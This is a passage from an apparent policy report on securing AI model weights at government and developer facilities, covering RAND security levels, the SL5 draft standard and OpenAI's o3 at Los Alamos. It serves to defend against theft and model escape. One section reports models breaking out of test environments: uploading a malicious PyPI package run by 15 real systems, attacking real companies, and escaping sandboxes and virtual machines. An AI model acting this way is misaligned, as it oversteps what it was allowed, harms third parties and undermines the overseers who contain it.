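In a May talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) made an informed guess that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028.

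Thiergart stressed that no company states its level publicly and that the estimate was a personal one. It may have been too high. According to the same talk, some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, whereas RAND expects a company at SL2 to store them only on servers. The estimate is also 18 months old, and the companies' security and attackers' tools have changed since then.

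RAND wrote its levels with human attackers in mind, but Thiergart argued that companies should also treat their own AI systems as a new kind of insider. Developers have since moved in that direction. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes model-weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by models used inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes running frontier training without live internet access.

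Precautions against a model escaping can also hinder theft, because in both cases the weights have to leave the building. But cutting a model off from the internet during training does not isolate every server that stores its weights, so it is not enough for a company to reach SL5.

### What a government site would have to match

None of the three companies appears to have published a general standard for governments that want to hold its weights, and Anthropic's policy contains no terms for such a transfer. A reasonable minimum for a developer to ask is the level of security it maintains itself, because a thief will go after the weaker copy. Judging by the companies' public commitments, that level means protection against well-resourced criminals and at least some insiders, which puts it between SL2 and SL3.

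A government site as secure as the developer's own would still increase the developer's risk. If each site had the 5 per cent yearly risk from the earlier illustration, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 9.75 per cent. A developer that will accept only a small increase needs the government site to be clearly more secure than its own.

A developer also has grounds to ask a government laboratory to meet SL4 for the most dangerous models. Anthropic thinks the industry should reach roughly that level for models that can automate AI research, but it hasn't promised to do so alone because it fears losing ground to competitors. A government laboratory has no commercial competitors, so it could adopt inconvenient safeguards that a company would resist, though its research would be slower.

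The security levels don't address a developer's distrust of the government receiving its model. RAND mostly assumed that the thief was a foreign state acting in secret, and warned that companies would have a significantly harder time if their own country's intelligence services used state power against them. A developer worried about what its government might do with a model would need legal limits on the government's use of it, even if the facility kept out foreign spies.

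### Why accreditation does not give an SL number

Governments already have ways of approving secure computer systems and buildings, and an official might reasonably ask why those are not enough. Three US approvals come up most often.

| Approval | What it covers | Place in RAND's benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | Commercial cloud services that hold the most sensitive unclassified federal data | One of about 40 measures that SL4 adds to SL3 |
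| Impact Level 6 | Cloud services that hold Defense Department information classified up to Secret | Not on the list |
| ICD 705 | Rooms and buildings for the most closely held intelligence (SCIFs) | Not on the list by name, but SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and compartmented information |

An accrediting official checks whether a system or room meets the rules for a category of information, whereas RAND considers which attackers would fail to get a very large file out. These concerns overlap, so RAND borrowed from government standards, but it included each standard as a single item in a long list. At SL4, it lists output limits, confidential computing and specialised hardware for external connections separately from FedRAMP High, so a cloud service could hold that approval without having any of them.

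Impact Level 6 raises a similar difficulty. Its cleared staff and separation from the public internet are advantages over most commercial systems. But a classified network may connect many sites and serve many users, while SL3 and higher levels are mainly meant to reduce the number of people, machines and connections that could expose the weights.

A SCIF's walls, locks and guards may satisfy much of what RAND wants at SL5, and everyone inside may have the highest clearance. But if the weights sit on an ordinary server and a researcher has full permission to read the file, the site lacks the copy-resistant interface that RAND requires at SL3. In RAND's view, strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one way in. RAND cites breaches at several US intelligence agencies as evidence that heavy spending on security does not prevent serious losses.

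Accreditation still provides security measures that companies struggle to build. Thiergart judged US clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry, partly because so many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and thought that strict information compartments would reduce companies' productivity too much. A research site with a few dozen people could tolerate these drawbacks more easily than a company with thousands of employees, but it would have to give up some foreign researchers or find another way to vet them.

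RAND offered its lists as a guide for security teams and explicitly not as a complete standard or a compliance regime, so an official body could not simply add an SL number to an existing certificate. A developer and a government would have to go through the measures one at a time and agree on what would satisfy each one. The developer's security staff would then need to inspect the site, including any classified systems that handle the weights, or accept the word of someone who had.

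## The SL5 draft standard: a facility built to resist states

RAND's lists name protections without showing how the rooms, networks and staff would fit together, so nobody could build a secure site from them alone. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a fuller plan, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, which by then had a technical group of about 100 people from AI companies, government security and data-centre firms. They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), but say these people do not necessarily endorse the whole text.

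Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Later versions will build on existing government rules, including those for Impact Level 6.

The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public. They work for years, spend up to $1 billion, and use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues intend the draft mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research. A government laboratory with a few dozen scientists would face the same attacker but would need to move far less data and run far fewer experiments, so it could tolerate some restrictions more easily.

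### The building

The draft divides a site into Red Zones, where people may store or process protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. One building can contain both. Red Zones follow a subset of ICD 705, the directive for SCIFs. An operator worried only about theft of the weights can use a smaller subset than an operator also worried about sabotage or the loss of research secrets.

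The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier that muffles speech. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must not open. Every entrance has a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors to detect anyone following another person in. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers.

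Computers also give off faint radio signals and cause small changes in the power supply, and a skilled eavesdropper can extract information from both. Protection against this is called TEMPEST. A Red Zone has radio shielding and its own power conditioning, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Racks that process protected weights need a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues give another reason to shield the racks: an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to send out messages. They have not settled whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels.

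A laboratory that already has SCIFs would have a head start on much of this, but the draft is stricter in places. For example, ordinary SCIF rules require hardened, alarmed conduits only for cables that carry unencrypted data, while the draft requires them for all traffic, encrypted or not, that leaves a Red Zone from the machines holding the weights.

### A network inside a network

Everything in the Red Zones runs on what the draft calls the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the outside world. The network can join several buildings, such as a remote data centre and an office in San Francisco, over encrypted links. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart said it would be extremely hard to get a company's best engineers to move to the desert, so offices in cities matter. But each office must be a Red Zone, and nobody can log in from home.

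An intruder at one site on the SL5 Network may therefore be able to reach another, as on a classified network. To reduce that risk, data at each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this would protect a long-distance link from a state.

The weights are kept in smaller isolated networks called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other. Only software inside an enclave can access the protected weights, so training, fine-tuning, interpretability research and ordinary use of the model happen there. Staff elsewhere on the SL5 Network can send prompts to the model and receive its answers through a controlled interface.

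Transfers too large for that interface have to travel on encrypted physical media. A government site built to the draft would probably receive its copy of a model this way, on a drive carried from the developer's enclave to its own. Both sides would need a secure way to transport the drive and exchange its decryption key.

### The limit on outgoing data

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. The limit is meant to work even if an attacker has taken over the software undetected. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the limit, because it should depend on the model's size and the expected attackers.

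Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is one megabit per second and the model takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending out the whole file would take eight million seconds, or about 93 days. Suppose also that the model has 100 layers and that each layer produces 16,384 two-byte activations per token. The model would then produce about 3.3 megabytes of activations per token.

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time at one megabit per second |
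|---|---|---|
| A simple probe for one layer | 33 kilobytes | Under a second |
| A million tokens of text | About 4 megabytes | About half a minute |
| All activations for one token | 3.3 megabytes | 26 seconds |
| One layer's activations for a million tokens | 33 gigabytes | 3 days |
| The model's weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days |
| All activations for a million tokens | 3.3 terabytes | 303 days |

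At these sizes, the activations for about 300,000 tokens, the length of two or three novels, take up as much space as the model. A researcher would therefore have to analyse any large set of activations inside the enclave, as at SL4. Exporting the activations from a single layer is slow but possible, and the lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest one layer can be enough for some purposes.

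A limit of one megabit per second would not by itself stop the attacker the draft describes, who can work for years. A thief who hid the data in legitimate traffic and used a tenth of the connection would have the whole file in about two and a half years. Storing each parameter less precisely could halve that time. The stolen model might be out of date by then, but an operator could not rely on that. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also want operators to measure how much data leaves and check it for hidden messages.

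A small research site could choose a much lower limit. At ten kilobits per second, the same file would take about 25 years to copy out, but the connection could still carry around 300 tokens of text per second, enough for several dozen people to read continuously. A company whose models run thousands of experiments outside the enclave would find this limit much harder to accept.

The draft suggests several ways to save bandwidth, including removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. Safety researchers often need that reasoning, and they could still have access to it because text is much smaller than activations. The bandwidth limit does not protect small secrets. Thiergart said in 2025 that a valuable research idea can fit in a couple of lines of code, which would cross even a very slow connection almost at once.

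Developers have begun to use a weaker form of this protection. In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. It can block transfers when unusual traffic suggests theft, and it hoped to lower the limits until it would be very hard to finish stealing the weights before anyone noticed. It also found that setting the limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems.

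### The cost to exploratory research

Only approved software can run inside a Weight Enclave. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there and require all code to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters. The ban makes sense for security, since anyone who can type and run new code beside the weights can look for a way to copy them. But it also stops researchers from running a few lines of code, looking at the result and deciding what to try next, which is how many of them study a model's internals.

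Suppose a researcher would normally try 20 small changes in a day, each prompted by the result of the last. If testing and signing took two hours per change, approval alone would take 40 hours, a full working week. The draft sets no target for approval time. Time was already short in UK AISI's auditing game, which had no such rule.

Researchers could avoid some of the delay by developing their methods on open-weight models. The draft allows much more freedom outside the enclaves, where people can try code that has not had full human review. Once a method works, they can submit it for approval and then run it on the protected model. This approach suits a planned test, such as checking whether an existing probe responds to a new model. It is less useful when the protected model does something unexpected that no open-weight model does, because researchers have to explore the protected model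 itself.

Another solution would be to approve a flexible set of tools in advance. A researcher could ask an approved program to record a certain layer, train a probe on chosen examples or fine-tune the model on a new dataset without submitting new code. However, the more the tools can do, the harder it is to be sure that nobody can use them to copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine individually harmless operations to get data out. One remedy is to approve whole sequences of operations, but researchers doing exploratory work do not know the sequence beforehand.

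The rules for incoming data also create a problem for safety research. The draft requires operators to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for content that could attack an AI system, including jailbreaks and poisoned training examples. Safety researchers use such material deliberately, for example to test whether a model resists jailbreaks or to plant a hidden behaviour, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. Human reviewers can release data that the automatic system has flagged, so this research is possible, but a research site would need reviewers who understand it. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that no current screening method is good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker.

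OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is the best evidence so far that stronger isolation slows research. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company paused some uses of frontier models in its research clusters and began moving its work to more isolated systems, starting with safety and alignment projects. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", with a significant number of projects involving the company's Astra model still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

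Part of that cost came from rebuilding systems that researchers were already using, which a new facility would avoid. But OpenAI did not describe anything as strict as a ban on interactive coding, so a site built to the draft might slow researchers more. A government that wants an SL5 laboratory for exploratory work should probably try the approval process on an open-weight model, where theft does not matter, before it builds anything, because a secure building will not help researchers who cannot do useful work under the rules.

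### Who may enter

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary employees to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one used for US security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. Checks recur every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

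The obligations also increase with each level. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at SenL-4 must give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 must accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. The operator monitors staff activity more closely at the higher levels.

People at SenL-5 can enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the operator logs everything they do. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, including at least one SenL-5 custodian. A single recruited or blackmailed custodian is therefore not enough to remove a model, although two working together might be.

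A visiting scientist would need either a long vetting process or constant supervision. Supervision could work for a visit of a week or two, but it would be expensive for a permanent team, because the site would need enough custodians on duty to escort people who might spend all day at a screen. Custodians would also need some technical knowledge to recognise a suspicious command.

### The chips

AI chips sit in servers that ordinary processors control. Thiergart and colleagues want the weights to stay safe even if an attacker has taken over the server, so each chip has to protect its own memory and run only code with an approved signature. It must also encrypt what it sends to other chips, prove to a remote user which chip it is and what software it is running, and resist physical tampering.

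No chip they describe as commercially available does all of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends partly on a secure area in the server's main processor, so the chip cannot block the server's access by itself. Commercial manufacturers also do not design their chips to resist physical attacks. Guards and locked rooms reduce that risk at a secure site but do not help if someone alters a chip before delivery.

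Manufacturers have to include these features before they finalise a design, which can be years before the chip goes on sale. A government laboratory faces the same wait if it buys the same chips as everyone else. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable chips will arrive in time, or whether the checks on sequences of operations could work for interpretability at all. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, which may answer some of these questions.

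### Where government has an advantage

The draft's first open question is whether private vetting can be good enough. A company can use only the records that the law lets private employers see. State laws, particularly those in California and Illinois, may also limit how closely it monitors its staff. Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, but think companies may still need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

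A government laboratory already has its own clearance system. It can use encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the commercial ones in the draft, and it can buy some components through the Trusted Foundry programme, which gives government projects access to vetted chip suppliers. Its buildings go through official accreditation, whereas the draft lets a company's own security chief or site manager approve the building. Thiergart and colleagues list whether this approval provides meaningful assurance as an unresolved question.

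Of these advantages, vetting may matter most because so many other protections depend on trustworthy custodians. But companies that contract with the government can also obtain the NSA-certified devices and use Trusted Foundry suppliers, and a classified contract might let a developer's staff obtain clearances. These measures could strengthen a developer-hosted enclave as well as a government site. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, vetting and facilities, which could serve either arrangement.

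### The model as an insider

A model in a Weight Enclave is already past the guards and doors. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that it might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the enclave, but version 0.1 has no measures specifically against this. They argue that many defences against spies would also work against a model, and expect later versions to deal with the threat more directly.

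That argument is reasonable for theft of the weights but weaker for other kinds of harm. To save bandwidth, the draft suggests letting the protected model write plans for experiments that less capable models carry out elsewhere on the SL5 Network. A harmful plan could be only a few kilobytes long. Background checks don't help either. The closest equivalent for a model is a test of its behaviour, and running such tests may be one of the reasons for building the site.

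Events in 2026 made the threat less hypothetical. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described how Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much fuller analysis. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

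All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for new employees to install a software package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

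In another exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it reached several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

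In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been misinformed. It revised that view in September. Mythos 5 had seen strong evidence that the internet was real and kept finding reasons to dismiss it. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs, the model still attacked, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

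Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide its actions. In its July account of the first three incidents, it reported that no model had tried to copy itself out or deliberately escape the test environment. The incidents are therefore evidence of recklessness, but they don't show that a model would try to steal its own weights.

### What an air gap would have changed

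Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. An air gap would have isolated them more reliably than a software setting, which can be wrong without anyone noticing. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on the configuration of the environment as its only layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to check the isolation before each evaluation and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision. It has also set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights.

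The same air gap would have made the tests harder to arrange. Outside partners usually run their exercises on their own machines and connect to the developer's model over the internet. Without that connection, the partner has to bring the exercise to the developer's site, or the developer has to deliver the model to the partner's. Tests that need the live internet could not take place in an air-gapped site. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one such test run by UK AISI, a separate incident that the institute reported in August.

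OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face after using a previously unknown software flaw to escape a supposedly sealed environment. An air gap would have kept them from reaching Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A model in an SL5 Network could similarly break out of one experiment and into another team's systems without touching the internet.

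The boundaries inside the site therefore matter as much as the one around it. The draft lets operators use virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share real hardware, to run experiments written by AI models. But OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the company's red-teaming agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and to communicate between isolated tasks. A research site that studies models with strong hacking skills would be safer running those experiments on separate physical machines, though it would need more hardware.

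## OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos National Laboratory

In May 2025, OpenAI brought the weights of one of its leading models to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico on physical media. This is the clearest public case of a government laboratory holding its own copy of a developer's model. Ten months later, the SL5 Task Force's draft proposed using physical media in a similar way to move a model between enclaves.

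### From agreement to delivery

OpenAI announced the agreement on 30 January 2025. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company promised to work with Microsoft to put o1 or a similar reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that it would move Venado to a classified network. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reports that OpenAI presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the new Trump administration.

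Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 article by Joshua Keating, gives the original account of the delivery. Keating had visited the laboratory in January. An OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards, carrying the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases. OpenAI may have used more than one case to carry spare copies or to keep encrypted files apart from their keys, since the weights would probably have fit in one. The company has not described the delivery publicly.

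On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that Venado was running o3 and had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August. If Vox is right, OpenAI delivered its weights about three months before Venado joined the classified network, and at first accepted a promise that the move would happen. Neither account describes how the laboratory protected the weights in the meantime.

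### The machine and its users

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built the Venado supercomputer in 2024. It has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which joins an ordinary processor to one designed for AI, and 920 chips with only ordinary processors. Vox puts its speed at about 10 exaflops, or ten billion billion calculations per second. In August 2025 it was the 19th-fastest in the world.

Los Alamos shares the installation with Sandia in Albuquerque and Lawrence Livermore near San Francisco. All three laboratories work on nuclear weapons for the NNSA. Their scientists use o3 from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that people came to depend on the model surprisingly fast.

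The laboratory listed three uses for Venado on the classified network: studying how plutonium ages, "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", and other urgent national security research. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so its scientists rely on simulations and on records of more than 1,000 earlier tests to judge whether the weapons still work. Officials also told Vox that AI might help them develop explosives less likely to go off in an accident, or components cheaper to make.

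Vox reports that the move to the classified network cut off some scientific projects that had been using Venado. A classified site for AI safety research would also exclude people, and many of the researchers who study models' internals work at universities or are not US citizens.

### Why OpenAI had to move the file

Scientists at the national laboratories could use OpenAI's models without having the weights, and by January 2025 they were already doing so regularly for hundreds of applications, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. But they could not send classified data to OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI had to bring the model to where the data was kept.

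The scientists' known uses of o3 require only black-box access. Los Alamos holds the weights because its network is closed, and nobody involved has mentioned a plan to study the model's internals. OpenAI's decision therefore shows that a developer will let a government site hold its weights when the site is secure, the work matters to national security and there is no other way to do it.

Safety research would not usually meet the last of these conditions, because a scientist who wants to read a model's activations rarely needs classified data. OpenAI could offer a room on its own premises and avoid creating another copy of the weights. The exception is research on whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, or with biological weapons where the relevant knowledge is secret. Testers may need to compare the model's answers with classified information, which would again be a reason to bring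 the model to the data.

OpenAI and Los Alamos had worked together on safety before the delivery, but their published work was about people using models. In a study announced in July 2024, the laboratory planned to measure how much GPT-4o helped experts carry out and troubleshoot standard laboratory tasks. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. This safety research is useful but doesn't require access to the weights.

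The staff's interests also affect how much safety research a site would produce. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that he and his colleagues did not discuss how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe. Several others were also unworried. These interviews suggest that a programme to study whether models pursue unintended aims would need to bring in specialists, though Vox spoke to only a few of the laboratory's roughly 18,000 employees on one visit.

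### What staff may do with the weights

OpenAI and the laboratory have published very little about the terms of the agreement.

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Who may use the model? | Researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories |
| Who decides what they may use it for? | OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review" of uses in nuclear security, but did not name the reviewers |
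| May staff read activations or fine-tune the model? | Nothing |
| Who administers the software, and who can open the weights file? | Nothing |
| What security did OpenAI require? | Nothing specific, although the laboratory planned from the start to use a classified network |
| May OpenAI inspect the system? | Nothing, except that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety |
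| Must the laboratory return or delete the weights? | Nothing |

The hardware would not prevent fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. If o3 had a trillion parameters (OpenAI has not published the number), training it on a million tokens would take six billion billion calculations. Venado could do that in about six seconds at a tenth of its top speed, not counting setup time. A million tokens is far more training data than UK AISI's blue team used to expose Cedar. The laboratory would need software that can train the model as well as run it, and OpenAI's permission.

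Vox reports that the records of past nuclear tests are now training data for AI, but it does not name the model. It could be o3 or one of Los Alamos National Laboratory's own foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. If staff fine-tuned o3 on those records, the altered weights would probably be classified automatically, because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment it exists.

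It is also unclear who runs the system from day to day. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the NNSA, so a private organisation holds even this "government" copy. Microsoft was to help with the deployment, but the laboratory's August announcement does not mention the company. Whoever has administrator rights on the servers that store the weights matters most for security, because they may be able to copy the file even if thousands of others can only chat with the model.

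OpenAI has given up some control because it can't remotely screen prompts or read logs for a model on a classified network, where the prompts themselves may be secret. Its researchers with security clearances could do some of this work at the laboratory, but OpenAI has described their role only as consultation.

### How secure the copy is

Los Alamos has several of the protections that companies find hardest to build. Its staff on classified work have clearances, guards control its buildings, and its computers have no connection to the wider internet. The chat interface also keeps ordinary users away from the weights, as RAND recommends from SL3 upwards. But neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has given the site a security level, and too little is public for outsiders to work one out. For example, nobody has said whether hardware limits how much data can leave the servers.

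Three laboratories share Venado over a network, which gives an intruder more possible entry points. Los Alamos is more cautious with some of its own nuclear data. It keeps the data on magnetic tapes, in a library that Grider showed Vox, because it considers the data too sensitive for an accessible network. A research team working in one building could keep a model's weights under similar conditions, but that would have prevented scientists in California from using the model.

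*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that air-gapped weapons networks are not immune to cyberattack. Its greater concern is the less restricted systems around them, where staff may prepare data or train models. As the laboratories' own systems become harder to penetrate, attackers have more reason to target partners with weaker security. Attackers seeking OpenAI's weights could therefore target the company's own servers, which held the same model.

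CSIS also gives a reason for putting AI models in nuclear laboratories. A state that broke in to steal a model might appear to be spying on nuclear weapons, and the United States could respond much more harshly than it would to commercial theft. Fear of that response might deter some thieves, but it would have little effect on a state that already spies on the laboratories and accepts the risk. CSIS recognises that the same confusion could also turn an ordinary theft into a dangerous confrontation. A developer would also be placing its model in one of the country's most attractive targets.

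### A model already on sale

OpenAI had released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025, a few weeks before it delivered the weights. Anyone could already pay to use the model, and competitors were close behind. A thief could have run the model without OpenAI's safeguards, but would have gained only abilities that others could already buy.

The o3 weights at Los Alamos are now less valuable to a thief than they were in 2025. As of December 2026, o3 is nearly 20 months old, and a thief who wants a capable model would do better to download an open-weight one. The risk that OpenAI accepted in 2025 was always going to shrink within a year or so, although the Los Alamos copy may still be sensitive if staff have trained it on secret data.

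Delivering an unreleased model would be a much bigger decision than delivering o3. The developer would be exposing its lead over competitors. If the model were as hard to control as the ones Mills's sources described in November, the developer would also be exposing something it considered too dangerous to sell. OpenAI's willingness to deliver o3 is weak evidence that it would deliver an unreleased model, even to the same building.

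### How delivery by hand delays updates

OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the laboratory announced in August 2025 that it was running OpenAI's "latest" reasoning model. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI appears to have announced a replacement for o3 by early December 2026. Los Alamos may have received one without saying so. OpenAI and the NNSA have both referred to "reasoning models" on Venado in the plural, and a classified site has little reason to publish each update.

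Customers of a hosted service get new models much sooner. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported in August that agencies could use GPT-5.6 through a FedRAMP-approved version of ChatGPT. OpenAI can update that service without sending anyone to the agencies. Commercial clouds on classified networks offer another way to deliver models, with different risks.

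Most of the delay probably comes from negotiating terms, checking the incoming files and testing the model on the new machine. The journey is a small part of it, since a courier can fly from San Francisco to New Mexico in a few hours, and installing a model can also be quick. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, about the Defense Department's decision to stop using Anthropic's model, reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, although retraining users takes much longer.

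At Los Alamos, more than three months passed between the agreement and the delivery, and about as long between the delivery and the announcement. Some of that time went to work that the laboratory would have to do only once, and scientists may have been using o3 before August. But open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, so if each new model took three months to deliver and approve, the laboratory would have only one to four months with it before anyone could download something comparable.

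A delay of that length would also rule out most testing before release, because outside evaluators often get a few weeks or less. A laboratory could receive unfinished versions of a model during training, start earlier, and have its tools working before the final version arrived. Each version would mean another delivery to guard and another copy to track or destroy.

Slow updates also affect safety. If OpenAI finds that a model gives dangerous answers or misbehaves in some new way, it can correct or withdraw the model on its own servers the same day. A copy on a closed network keeps the fault until someone brings in a new version or the laboratory switches the model off.

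A copy that never changes, however, helps scientists who want to repeat an experiment. Publishing their results would be harder, because they would normally have to get anything from a classified machine reviewed before showing it to people without a clearance, including most of OpenAI's staff.

### Other laboratories and the Genesis Mission

No other national laboratory has publicly announced a similar delivery. The closest case is Lawrence Livermore, which made Claude for Enterprise, the version of Anthropic's chatbot sold to organisations, available to the whole laboratory in July 2025. Washington Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* (2025) lists nuclear deterrence, energy and materials science among the intended uses, but the announcement does not mention a transfer of weights. Livermore's scientists can use models from two leading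 developers, but neither arrangement is known to give them access to a model's internals.

The most likely source of new deals is the Genesis Mission, a Trump administration programme, run by the Department of Energy, that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), the department announced more than $320 million to start building a shared research platform. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the programme had grown to $5 billion by July 2026, and that Los Alamos and Sandia were to lead 13 of its projects, on subjects such as fusion energy and nuclear fuel.

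The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the 24 organisations that signed memorandums with the department. These are early commitments, and some of the organisations had only expressed an interest in taking part. The department did not mention access to weights. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information, with separate agreements to follow for particular projects.

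Such an agreement could include research on a model's internals, but this is not one of the programme's priorities. Scoles (2026), in *Genesis is sold as AI for science*, found that the programme's first public challenges pointed towards nuclear weapons work. For that work, as on Venado, scientists mainly need a capable model running where their classified data is stored.

*A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, an August 2026 fact sheet in which Los Alamos National Laboratory seeks sustained investment, proposes evaluating AI's reliability, safety and security. The laboratory also wants to build its own frontier-class models from its experimental data. Its staff could study the internals of those models without a company's permission, and could practise guarding weights without putting a developer's at risk. However, studying those models would not show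 whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models had a hidden fault.

The laboratory's next two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, could provide a better test of what developers will accept. NNSA (2026) published plans for them in July, and HPE will build both with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Mission is for weapons research, while Vision is for less sensitive science, including the kind of work displaced from Venado. If OpenAI put a current model's weights on Vision, that would be evidence that the company does not insist on a classified weapons network. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory appears to have announced such a plan.

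## Commercial models on classified government clouds

Los Alamos runs o3 on its own supercomputer, but most agencies that want a frontier model for classified work rent one through a cloud company, which owns the chips and employs the administrators. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over who controls a model hosted this way, and their filings describe the arrangement in unusual detail.

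### Microsoft's isolated GPT-4

Microsoft provided the first prominent example. Manson (2024) reported in May that the company had deployed a model disconnected from the internet so that US intelligence agencies could use it on top-secret information. A Microsoft executive said no major language model had run in full isolation before. According to ITPro Today's *Microsoft Creates Top Secret Generative AI Service for U.S. Spies*, the model was based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft also had to move the main supporting software into the isolated cloud.

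McKay reports in *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies* that the work took 18 months and included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. Microsoft must have started in about November 2022, some months before OpenAI released GPT-4, and finished more than a year after the release. Microsoft could presumably deploy later models faster because the cloud already existed.

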